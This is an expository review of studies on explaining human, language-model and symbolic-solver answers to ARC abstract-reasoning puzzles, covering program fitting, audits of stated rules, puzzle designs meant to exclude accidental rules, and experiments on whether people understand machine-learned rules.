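In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) explain answers without looking inside the solver. They focus on wrong answers because a correct answer reveals little about how the solver reached it.

The human answers came from more than 1,700 people who attempted the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. LeGris and colleagues removed likely slips, such as large grids with only one or two wrong cells, and trivial answers, such as copies of the input. That left 7,402 wrong attempts. The machine answers came from two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second of which ran at high, medium or low reasoning effort. Both models reason in words before answering, unlike VARC and TRM. But the method needs only the puzzle and the answer grid, so researchers could also apply it to VARC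 and TRM.

For each wrong grid, the search starts from a reference program that solves the puzzle correctly. People wrote these programs for half of the puzzles, and a language model wrote them for most of the rest. Another language model then gets the puzzle, the reference program and the wrong grid, and proposes replacements for up to two, four or eight lines. It makes five attempts at each limit. A computer deletes any lines that no longer affect the result, runs each edited program on the test input, and keeps the ones that reproduce the wrong grid. (In grids of ten cells or more, up to two cells may differ.)

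Suppose a solver gets a new grid for the red-object puzzle, with objects of 4, 5 and 1 cells from left to right. It should paint the right object red but paints the left one instead. The reference program is `min(objects(grid), key=size)`, and either of these edits reproduces the mistake:

```
target = min(objects(grid), key=left_edge)
target = sorted(objects(grid), key=size)[1]
```

The first picks the leftmost object and the second picks the second smallest. On this grid they are the same object.

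The table shows how often the search found at least one such program. The human accuracy is an earlier estimate for a single attempt.

| Solver | Accuracy on training puzzles | Wrong attempts captured |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.63% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.28% | 54.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 50.96% | 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.02% | 62.8% |

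The figure for people covers all the public puzzles with a reference program, and would be 42.7% without the allowance for two cells. On the training puzzles, the method captured 52.5% of human errors, while trying all 16.7 million changes to a single line captured only 25.8%. The errors the method missed might need more edits, or extra lines, which it cannot add, and some may not follow any coherent rule.

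The median captured human error had two distinct programs, and some had as many as 12. LeGris and colleagues also tested the method on 148 errors they had created by altering programs, so they knew the right explanation for each. With three edits allowed, the method found some program for all but one of these errors, but it recovered the program that had produced the error in only about 62% to 65% of cases. The success rate on real errors is probably lower, because the rule a real person or network used may not be expressible in this language.

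### Shorter programs and wrong properties

The fitted programs tended to be shorter than the reference programs, which might mean that people oversimplify. Because the method can shorten a program but not lengthen it, LeGris and colleagues also ran a control, using the same procedure with the correct grid in place of the wrong one. On the training puzzles, programs fitted to human errors were 19.1% shorter than the reference, compared with 5.2% for the control. They attribute the 13.9-percentage-point difference to the errors themselves. Machine errors showed the same pattern, more strongly for less accurate models.

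This control may be a little too easy. The reference program already produces the correct grid, so the language model can leave it almost unchanged. To produce a wrong grid, the model has to break part of the program, which can make other lines irrelevant. Some of the extra shortening might therefore come from having to make a real edit. The control also doesn't show how easily the method could capture a wrong grid that no rule had produced. Testing the method on made-up wrong grids would help show how meaningful the 49.1% is.

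A language model then sorted the programs for the training puzzles by type of error. In 45.2% of captured human errors, the program applied the right operation but used the wrong property or value. In one puzzle, for example, the least common shape should turn red and the others blue, but many people seem to have made the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two demonstrations but fails on the third. In another 11.9%, the program left out part of the rule, and in 10.8% it applied the wrong kind of change to the right objects. The language model found no fitting category for 22.3%.

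LeGris and colleagues suggest that people settle for a rule that is good enough instead of checking it against every demonstration. The shape puzzle fits this idea well. However, only 22.6% of the captured human errors had programs that reproduced even one demonstration. If the remaining programs were the rules people used, those people looked at several demonstrations and adopted a rule that explained none of them. Someone could have found a good rule and applied it badly, in which case the program describes the slip. Otherwise, the program may not be the rule the person used.

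The programs do carry some information about whether a person or a machine made the error. A classifier used only how often each operation appeared, relative to the reference program, to tell human errors from machine errors on the same puzzle. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference was harder to detect for models that were more accurate than people.

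A fitted program is a rule that the person or model may have applied, and it is often only one of several that fit the grid. LeGris and colleagues warn that such a program is "not by itself a process-level description" of how someone arrived at a rule.

### Explaining one answer

Suppose a predictor solves the original red-object puzzle, and someone asks why it painted the left object red. If a program had produced the grid, the reader could point to `size` in the code and confirm its role by editing the object list. The studies of puzzle vectors show only that the network groups this puzzle with others that involve recolouring. Miyanishi and Morimura's method could show how far a disturbance at one cell spreads. A fitted program can't show whether the network responded to size or position, because the answer is correct and the unedited reference program already reproduces it in either case.

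Anyone who can run the predictor can instead feed it new grids with the same puzzle vector and measure how often each candidate rule gives the same output. If one rule kept matching, the tester could reasonably say that the network behaves as though it follows that rule.

But the network may not follow any short rule. With three demonstrations per puzzle, VARC solved all ten test inputs for only 2% of the puzzles in ConceptARC at Scale. On the other puzzles, it might have applied a wrong rule consistently or responded to different features in different grids. In the second case, no short program would match it on every grid, and the best explanation would be a rule with exceptions. A user who wants a rule that always holds could run the fitted program and submit its grid instead of the network's. The program would then faithfully explain the submitted grid, but the network would no longer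 be the solver.

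## Whether stated rules match the answers and the intended idea

Language models will usually state a rule along with their answer grid if asked, so nobody has to fit a program to the answer afterwards. But the stated rule may not describe the grid, and even if it does, it may not be the rule the puzzle's author intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues checked for both problems by hand for three models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised October 2026).

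### Sorting rules by hand

The team chose ConceptARC because each of its puzzles involves one simple idea, such as "inside and outside", so the author's intention is fairly clear. They count its 480 test inputs as separate tasks. The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had one attempt per task and had to return a rule in English followed by a grid. In the main comparison, the models reasoned at medium effort and could run Python code. They received the grids either as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as images. For comparison, the team used unpublished rules from participants in the original ConceptARC study by Moskvichev and colleagues. Those participants saw images.

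The team sorted the rules into three classes. A correct-intended rule captures the author's idea. A correct-unintended rule works on the demonstrations but relies on something other than that idea. An incorrect rule fails on the demonstrations. One person classified each rule, a second reviewed the classification, and the team discussed any disagreements.

To see how much the result depended on who did the sorting, four people independently classified the same 192 rules. Any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

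$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa averaged 0.70, which implies that raters would agree about 49% of the time by chance. Researchers usually call 0.70 substantial agreement, but two raters gave different labels to about one rule in seven.

In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule works on the demonstrations, but the grid Gemini gave with it was wrong. The numbers are only labels, which a person looking at coloured squares would not see.

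In another puzzle, the answer is a single cell in the colour at the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often and return the second smallest of them. Suppose the input is a row of red, grey and light blue, which the text version writes as 2, 5, 8. Each number occurs once, and 5 is both the second smallest and in the middle. If grey and light blue swapped places, the rule would still return grey, but the right answer would be light blue. Claude's rule gave the right grid on the actual test input, so its score did not reveal the problem.

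The table shows the results for text. The last four columns divide the correct grids by the kind of rule that came with them.

| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
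| People (images) | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Beger and colleagues stress that an unintended rule differs from the idea the puzzle was meant to test but isn't a mistake in itself.

The human figure is the least certain. Almost 19% of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises the figure from 7% to 8.9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, which is very unlikely, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's. Unclear rules might well be wrong more often than clear ones, though. The original study also collected rules only from people who had solved the puzzle, so nobody knows what rules led to the wrong answers. Nobody has tested whether people given digits instead of colours might also notice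 numerical patterns.

Beger and colleagues did test how much a newer model, GPT-5.2, depends on the digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "!" or "?", which doesn't change the puzzles themselves. In two runs on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, its score fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles has tied the model to the usual digits. But unfamiliar notation might also be harder to read, so the drop doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 uses rules like Gemini's.

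With images, the models stated the intended rule much more often than they drew the right grid. o3 drew the right grid for only 29.2% of the tasks but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. The corresponding figures were 6.9% and 14.4% for Claude, and 5.8% and 23.5% for Gemini. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. With text, grid accuracy instead overstated o3's grasp of the intended rules, since o3 drew the right grid for 75.6% of the tasks but stated the intended rule for only about 57%.

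All these figures come from a single run. When the team ran each model three times on 48 of the text tasks, the overall percentages hardly changed, but the rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of the tasks. Inconsistency between raters explains part of this, but probably not all of it, because two raters looking at the same rule agreed 85% of the time, while rules from two runs got the same label only 66% to 71% of the time.

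### When the rule and the grid agree

The team also checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, regardless of whether the grid was right. With text, the rule matched the grid in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude.

The rates with images were similar (97.4% for o3), but the raters must have judged those cases leniently. In roughly 94 of the 480 image tasks, o3 gave the intended rule but a wrong grid, although applying that rule exactly would have produced the right one. The raters seem to have counted such cases as matches when they blamed the mistake on misreading the image. They recorded visual errors of this kind in 49.1% of o3's image tasks.

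Beger and colleagues conclude that the rules are "reasonable proxies" for the models' reasoning. The high agreement shows that the models rarely state one rule and produce an unrelated grid, but not that the rule caused the answer, since a model could produce a grid in some other way and then write a rule to fit it.

A match between the stated rule and the grid is better evidence that the two are connected when the grid is wrong, because a grid can be wrong in so many ways that a coincidental match is unlikely. In 52.1% of o3's wrong answers to text tasks, the stated rule fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way. o3's rules and grids nearly always matched, so most of these rules probably had something to do with the wrong grids. Beger and colleagues did not run the stronger test of editing a rule to see whether the grid changed with it.

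In *PotARCin*, some of the same researchers (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models newer than o3, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They had each model write its rule as a Python program and ran the program on about 300 further examples of the same puzzle, rather than sorting the rules by hand. In separate tests, the model had to judge whether five grid pairs followed the rule, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work out an input from an output.

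The five models drew the right test grid for between 63% and 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five further tests for only 21% to 58%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. But models also often contradicted their own rule in the other tests, even when their program was correct. Each test was a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its earlier program and may have worked out a different rule. Whatever the cause, a correct program in one conversation doesn't reliably predict what the model will do in the next.

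### Several programs for one puzzle

If a symbolic solver runs a program to get its grid, that program caused the answer. But the program may not be the intended one, because the solver can only check it against the demonstrations.

*Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) describes a puzzle in which one sequence of programs would fit two demonstrations with horizontal lines but fail on the test input, where the lines are vertical. Another sequence passes the test but repeats a shift a fixed number of times, so it would stop short on a longer grid. A reader could notice either limitation in the code without running it.

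In some puzzles, even a careful person couldn't tell which rule is right. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* shows one in which a red box turns blue depending on where blue lines would go if extended. The lines may have to pass through the box, or only touch it. The contest allows two attempts, and the neural predictor VARC gave one answer for each reading.

People who write programs for existing puzzles can also disagree about how far a rule extends. *PotARCin* discusses a puzzle with 3-by-3 grids, where the position of the grey cell in each row determines the row's new colour. One published program for generating more examples makes only 3-by-3 grids. Another makes wider grids and divides each row into three regions, so that the region containing the differently coloured cell determines the new colour. Both versions fit the demonstrations, although Beger and colleagues think a solver would have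 little reason to infer the second.

Several teams have reported how many of their programs fitted every demonstration and how many of those then got the test right. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports the most recent figures. In that study, the language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote a Python program straight after each answer grid. Because the model had already written the grid, the program doesn't explain it. But if the program reproduces all the demonstrations, the system runs it on the test input and generally chooses its output over the model's own grid. The table compares these results with those of the solvers from earlier sections.

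| Solver | Puzzles | Programs that fitted every demonstration | Of these, right on the test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGA | 160 about objects, ARC-AGI-1 | 63 | 57 | 10% |
| 2020 contest winner | the same 160 | 79 | 64 | 19% |
| MADIL | 400 public evaluation, ARC-AGI-1 | 69 | 57 | 17% |
| Joffe and Eliasmith's solver | the same 400 | 134 | 12 | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | public evaluation, ARC-AGI-2 | 98 | 76 | 22% |
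| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned | public evaluation, ARC-AGI-2 | 37 | 27 | 27% |

Between a tenth and just over a quarter of the programs failed, except with Joffe and Eliasmith's solver, whose language makes it unusually easy to fit a demonstration by accident. The puzzles differ between rows, so small differences in the failure rates don't mean much. The 98 programs include some pairs written for the same test input.

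The share of unintended programs must be at least as high as the failure rate, because a program that fails the test can't be the intended rule. It could be much higher, because an unintended program can still pass. For example, `left_edge` passes in the red-object puzzle. MADIL's program for the four-quarters puzzle would also pass if it required a black background, because, as Ferré notes, the test input has one too.

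Finding the true share would require an audit like the one done on o3's rules. Beger and colleagues know of no earlier ARC study, on program synthesis or anything else, that analysed a solver's rules, and nobody seems to have published such an audit of a symbolic solver since. Ferré examined only the MADIL programs that failed. The 57 evaluation programs that passed would be a good place to start. An auditor could also run them on newly generated examples, as *PotARCin* does with programs written by language models.

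The closest thing to such an audit comes from outside ARC. *FrAngel* (2018) describes a synthesiser that writes programs from test cases, and reports that 7 of 100 programs passed all their test cases but were not completely correct. One came from a task with a single example, and any reasonable second example would have ruled it out. Another failed only on a narrow class of inputs. It had several variants, and ruling out each one would have required a different, specially made example. The second kind of error is the harder problem for ARC, because a puzzle's author can't foresee every accidental rule.

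Systems that take a vote among programs, like Greenblatt's, give an auditor no single program to examine. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes one in which even programs that fail some of the demonstrations can vote. The weight of a candidate grid is

$$\text{weight} = \text{count} + 1000 \times \text{accuracy}$$

where the count is the number of programs that produced the grid and the accuracy is the average share of demonstrations they got right. A grid from 300 programs with an average accuracy of 0.9 would have a weight of 1,200. It would beat a grid from 100 programs that fitted every demonstration, which would have a weight of 1,100.

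### The 2020 contest winner on ConceptARC

ConceptARC's variations on each idea are a less direct way to check whether a solver's rules are the intended ones. Moskvichev and colleagues ran the winner of the 2020 contest, a program that searches over chains of grid operations, on all 480 test inputs, with three attempts at each. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports that the program solved 52%, while people solved 91%. On a separate set of 48 very simple tasks, the program solved 81% and people solved 95%.

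The solver did best at extending lines to a boundary (77%) and worst at copying (23%), while people scored at least 83% on every concept. Moskvichev and colleagues take this as evidence that the solver had not developed the abstractions that ARC is meant to test. But the solver starts a new search for every puzzle, so nothing it finds in one copying puzzle carries over to the next. The 23% score could mean that its successful programs relied on accidents, or that those programs were sound but its 142 operations couldn't express solutions to the other copying puzzles.

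Moskvichev and colleagues found the program's errors "typically less interpretable than those of humans". They thought this unsurprising because the program combines grid operations without any concept of what they are for. A sample of people's wrong answers included careless slips, blank or copied grids from people who had given up, and many near misses. In one copying puzzle, a person correctly copied an object into a blue rectangle but deleted the original, while the program's answer showed no sign of copying. In another puzzle, a person extended a line to the boundary as required but also turned the original object into a solid rectangle. The program did not extend the line properly.

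That result counts against the idea that symbolic solvers are easier to understand. However, the team was discussing the answer grids, not the chain of named operations that produced each of the program's answers. Printing the chain for the copying puzzle might have shown exactly where the program went wrong, but it wouldn't have made the error look sensible, because the program had no partly correct idea for a reader to recognise.

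The team also found a few puzzles where the right answer is a copy of the test input. The contest programs can fall back on copying the input, so they may get these right without finding any rule.

### Puzzles built to have one rule

A puzzle's designer can also try to exclude unintended rules in advance. Nguyen and Trinh did this for a corpus of 12,000 rules, each a short program in a purpose-built language. They used one kind of check for the rules and another for the puzzles.

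The check on rules makes sure that no two do the same thing. Nguyen and Trinh ran each candidate on a fixed set of test cases and recorded its outputs and errors in a list of 572 entries. A new rule had to differ from every accepted rule in at least three entries. For the 10,000 rules in the newer part of the corpus, they started with 89,600 candidates, all with different code, but only 37,102 passed. Most of the rest duplicated another candidate's behaviour, often after a rotation or reflection.

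The puzzle check ensures that the examples point to the right rule. Each puzzle has six grid pairs, five demonstrations and a test. The computer collects up to eight accepted rules that behave similarly to the right one, along with every program that differs from it in a single element. Each of these competitors must be wrong on at least two of the six pairs, so whichever pair serves as the test, at least one of the other five rules the competitor out.

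The red-object puzzle would fail this check. Replacing `size` with `left_edge` changes one element, and the resulting program is right on all four pairs. The puzzle's author could fix this by moving the smallest object to the middle in the first two demonstrations. The leftmost-object program would then be wrong on two pairs, which would be a good reason to reject it.

Every step of the right rule must also make a difference in at least two pairs. Finally, a set of 12 crude solvers must all fail on the puzzle. These try things like copying the input, cropping it or swapping two colours, and they had solved 15.7% of the puzzles from one of Nguyen and Trinh's earlier generators. The colours change from pair to pair as well, with a small key at the edge of each input to show what each one stands for. This makes it hard for a rule like Gemini's, which depends on the colours' numbers, to fit by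 accident. Nguyen and Trinh tried to build puzzles for 18,635 of the newer rules and succeeded for 13,166, from which they chose the final 10,000. (An earlier set of 2,000 rules faced stricter competition, from all 2,500 programs in a pool.)

They note that a puzzle singles out its rule only from this finite list of competitors, so a rule that differs in two elements, or that their language can't express, might still fit. They did not test whether people could find the rules, and some look very unnatural. One rule selects the object with the smallest anti-diagonal span, shifts it up by one cell, and draws the original above the shifted copy. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B solved at most 5 of 30 such puzzles. The checks can therefore exclude many accidental rules, but the right rule may still not be the first one a person would think of.

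### Spotting an unintended rule before it fails

Most puzzles haven't been through such checks, so a reader may have to judge the rule alone. Beger and colleagues' percentages, converted into numbers of tasks, suggest how much that could help by showing how often each kind of rule came with a wrong grid when the models worked from text.

| Model | Wrong grids among intended rules | Wrong grids among unintended rules |
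|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 275 (4%) | 61 of 137 (45%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 221 (5%) | 48 of 105 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64 of 276 (23%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |

(Claude's figures are higher partly because about 20 of its grids were right but in the wrong format.)

A reader who distrusted every o3 answer with an unintended rule would have caught 61 of its 117 wrong answers without knowing the correct grids. If they had also distrusted answers whose rules failed on the demonstrations, which are easier to detect, they would have caught 103, but they would also have doubted 99 of its 363 right answers. An ordinary reader would do worse, because the raters had the authors' own rules to compare with.

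Scoring only the output grids would have missed many of the unintended rules. More than half of o3's unintended rules came with a correct grid, so only someone who read the rules would have known that they might fail on a different input.

A reader who doesn't know the puzzle author's intention can still use a stated rule to decide what to test next. If the solver returns `min(objects(grid), key=left_edge)` for the red-object puzzle, the obvious next test is a grid with the smallest object on the right. With a direct grid predictor, the reader would first have to guess that position might matter. If a language model states the rule in words, the reader knows what to test but can't be sure the model will follow that rule on the new grid, as a saved program would.

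In one puzzle, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule was to choose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the share of its bounding box that its visible cells fill. This works on the demonstrations because the bottom shape is partly covered, and Beger and colleagues note that it would also work on the puzzle's other test inputs. No score on that puzzle would have revealed the rule's flaw, but anyone who reads the rule can look for a counterexample, such as a thin plus sign lying on top of a solid square. If the plus sign is 5 cells across and the square is 7, the plus sign fills 36% of its box and the visible part of the square fills 82%, so the rule picks the shape on top.

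## Whether people understand the rules

Readers can spot a flaw in a stated rule only if they understand the rule. Xu, Ferré, Lim and their colleagues all described their solvers' programs or predictions as easy to understand or interpretable, but none of them tested this on readers. This gap extends beyond ARC, as Stan and colleagues found that experiments with human subjects "are scarce" among the studies of symbolic explanation they reviewed. The best evidence comes from neighbouring fields, where researchers have given people rules that a computer learned from examples. There is also one large ARC study, in which people wrote rules for one another.

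### Learned rules as teaching material

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates three grades of machine learning that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its rule to people, who then do better at the task than they would by studying the data alone. A symbolic ARC solver that prints its program is strong by this standard, but calling it ultra-strong would require testing whether the program helps people do the task.

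*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, in 2018. They measured how comprehensible a program is by showing it to people briefly, then counting how many questions about new cases those people answered correctly. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who already knew some logic and Prolog, a programming language made of logical rules. The task disguised the relation "grandparent" as part of an invented branch of chemistry.

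One group of 22 students first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one managed it. The other 21 averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 7. They then saw the rules that a learning program had found, and averaged 5.2 on a similar test. Some of that gain could have come from practice, but a second group of 21, who saw the rules straight away and took only one test, averaged 4.3. So the rules helped, at least for students who could read Prolog.

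In a companion experiment, 78 students answered seven questions about each of four programs describing family relations. The programs had uninformative names, so students had to work out what each one computed. Some versions included a helper, equivalent to "parent", which saved writing separate rules for mothers and fathers.

| Relation | Rules without helper | Rules with helper | Average score (out of 7) | Students who named it correctly |
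|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 5.7 | 28 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 5.9 | 50 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 6.2 | 54 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 32 |

Students did best on great-grandparent, which has the most rules when written without the helper. They did worst on ancestor, which is fairly short but calls itself, so a reader has to track how many generations back the program has gone. Everyone saw great-grandparent third and ancestor fourth, so practice may have raised the great-grandparent scores and tiredness may have lowered the ancestor scores. The helper raised scores only for great-grandparent under the hardest conditions, and that effect was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

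Students who could say what a program computed also answered more questions about it correctly. For the ancestor program, they averaged 5.8 correct answers, compared with 3.1 for the other students. They may have recognised the concept and skipped the code, or worked out the concept by reading the code. If recognition matters, readers should find "the smallest object" easy in almost any notation, and have much more trouble with an operation that doesn't match an idea they already know.

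### When a correct rule makes people worse

A correct rule can still do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game using rules learned by a program called MIPlain. The game had the same underlying structure as noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A player has a "pair" when they hold two territories of a winning set and the third is free.

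From 90 people recruited online, the team selected 58 whose first attempts were neither very good nor very bad, and split them at random into two groups of 29. Everyone answered 15 questions about the best move, practised on nine more, and then answered 15 rotated or flipped versions of the original questions. During practice, both groups learned which moves were right, but only one group also got explanations, in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules. The effect of the explanations is

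$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{unaided}}$$

where each $C$ is a group's average accuracy after practice. A negative $E$ means that people would have been better off without the explanation.

| Position | MIPlain's rule, in words | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none | Helped (p = 0.028) |
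| Win in three moves | Make exactly one pair, and once your opponent has broken it, use the two-move rule | Hurt (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window. A rule must be short enough for people to take in, or they will learn only part of it and play worse. It must also take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. The one-move rule doesn't save effort, since a player can simply look for a winning move. The three-move rule is too long to take in, because it has seven clauses (separate logical statements) when written out in full.

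The idea is plausible, but this is a weak test of it. The team used participants' written answers to estimate how many clauses people could manage, two for the online sample and four for the student sample, and then used those limits to explain results from the same experiment. The performance analysis included only nine students and found no significant effect among them.

People could also use a rule without being able to state it. When another 30 online participants described their strategy for two-move positions, only 2 of 37 answers from the group with explanations were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from the other group. Researchers who test understanding by asking people to state a rule may therefore miss people who can use it.

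Before creating the island game, the team had tested ordinary noughts and crosses with undergraduates, German schoolchildren and people online, and found no consistent effect. The adults already knew the game, so they had little to learn from the explanations. ARC would have the same problem, since people can solve many of the puzzles unaided. For the rule that every one-cell object turns black, Lei and colleagues' solver produces an eight-line program with two pointers. A reader who already sees the rule gains nothing from the program and might even be confused by it.

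Prior learning also affects how well people understand rules. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood some pairs of tasks better when they learned one before the other, and that for some pairs, explanations of the first task improved understanding of the second. Someone new to an ARC language might therefore understand its programs better after starting with a few easy ones. Rules in plain English can also be hard to learn from. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by language models "do not yet suffice" to teach people a strategy for active learning.

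### Looking at the candidates

In those experiments, a computer had already chosen a rule. Some office software writes small programs from a user's examples, and because many programs can fit the same examples, the user often has to help choose one. Microsoft once released a tool of this kind for extracting data from text, and expert users complained that they couldn't see what it was doing. The company added an option to display the program, but one of the experts found it hard to understand, saying, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

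Mayer, Soares and colleagues tell this story in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015), and tested two ways of doing better. The first, a program viewer, paraphrased the chosen program in English and offered alternatives for each part. The second ran several fitting programs on the user's file, found a place where their results differed, and asked the user which result was right.

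The 29 participants, most of them experienced programmers, each extracted data from three files: a list of banks, a page of search results and a scientific log. Each person used a basic interface for one file, added the viewer for another and added the questions for the third. The researchers chose places in the files that needed care before the study began, and counted the errors made there.

| | Program viewer | Questions |
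|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors than the basic interface? | Yes, p = 0.06 | Yes, p = 0.01 |
| Participants who used it | 13 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Average usefulness rating (out of 7) | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Mayer and colleagues call both reductions significant, though the viewer's reduction misses the usual 5% threshold. They found no significant difference in errors between the viewer and the questions, and neither slowed people down. They were surprised that fewer than half the participants used the viewer, even though the system opened it automatically. This low use also makes it hard to attribute the viewer's effect to people reading programs. They suggest that people with the viewer may have spent longer looking for errors, although the completion times don't show this.

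For the red-object puzzle, a system that asked questions could show a grid with the smallest object in the middle and ask which object should turn red. Anyone who understood the puzzle could answer without reading code, and the answer would show whether the rule uses `size` or `left_edge`. This is a good way to find the intended rule, but the person might still not understand how the final program works.

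In *Interpretable Program Synthesis*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried showing people the search itself. Their system writes regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and can try more than 20,000 of them in 20 seconds. A user could watch a chart of its progress, look at samples of the patterns it had tried, or explore a tree showing how it had built them. The user could also tell it to favour or avoid a branch of the tree.

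Eighteen students each had 20 minutes for one task with this system and 20 minutes for another with an ordinary synthesiser that showed only a progress bar while it searched. Eleven succeeded with the search visible and five without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Nearly everyone succeeded on the easy task either way. On the two hard tasks combined, 5 of 12 attempts succeeded with the search visible and none of 12 without it (p = 0.037), but the team looked at the hard tasks separately only after the overall result was inconclusive.

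It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from understanding. The new system gave people both more information and more control, so a student could succeed by steering the search towards a promising branch without knowing why it had failed before. Ten students reported gaining more insight into the process, but others misread operations such as `repeat`, pursued a wrong idea for too long or felt overloaded by the options. Thirteen of the 18 preferred the tree to the other views, and nobody preferred the chart.

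For ARC, this is some evidence that the history of a search, which a finished program leaves out, can be useful to people. But the students were trying to get a working program. Someone who wants to know why the solver chose `size` in a solved ARC puzzle has a different task, and might have less patience for a tree of rejected programs.

### Instructions for another person

*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest thing to a reader experiment on ARC itself. People explained 400 ARC puzzles to each other, producing a collection called LARC. One person, the describer, saw the demonstrations and wrote down what to expect in the input, how big the output should be and what to do. The researchers kept the description only if the describer then solved the puzzle. Another person, the builder, tried to draw the output for a new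 input grid using the description, without seeing the demonstrations. The analysis covers 323 participants recruited online.

At least one builder succeeded using at least one description for 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), but builders drew the right grid in only about 50% of attempts. The first figure is much higher because a puzzle counted as solved after a single success. If every attempt had an even chance, three attempts per puzzle would produce at least one success on 87.5% of puzzles. The 50% figure is the better guide to how often someone can follow an unfamiliar rule, but it isn't the success rate of a random description, because the researchers used a procedure to select which descriptions to try again.

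This tests whether people can simulate a rule, and some builders failed even though the rules were in ordinary language and the describers had shown that they could solve the puzzles themselves. Builders could fail because a description was vague, or because they miscounted cells while drawing. The describers' own success rate was only about 75%, so some of the builders' failures were probably slips or trouble with the grid rather than with the wording. Describers improved with practice but builders didn't, which Acquaviva and colleagues attribute to builders having no control over the quality of the descriptions they received.

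The researchers also labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions to see how they differed from code. People used many of the same ideas as programmers, such as conditions and loops ("keep going until"). About half the phrases mentioned objects, and three quarters of those described where things were relative to each other. But the descriptions drew on a much wider range of concepts than an ARC language normally has. A person can write that one shape should "bump into" another and trust the reader to understand, while a programmer needs an exact operation such as `move_until_touches_block`.

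Much of what people wrote was not an instruction at all. Statements that set the scene and checks on the result were each about as common as the steps themselves. People also often repeated a step in different words. For the red-object puzzle, a description in this style might read:

| Part | Example | Is it in the two-line program? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scene | There are three blue shapes on a black background. | No |
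| Step | Colour the smallest shape red. | Yes |
| Restatement | That means the one made of the fewest squares. | Only in the definition of `size` |
| Check | You should end up with one red shape and two blue ones. | No |

A symbolic solver could fill in some of the missing parts automatically. It could print its object list to set the scene, and run the program on a demonstration so that readers could check their understanding. LARC suggests that such additions are worth trying, but it doesn't show that they would help, because it didn't test whether builders did worse without the extra sentences. It also didn't give any builders a program to follow, so the 50% isn't evidence about whether people find code harder than English.

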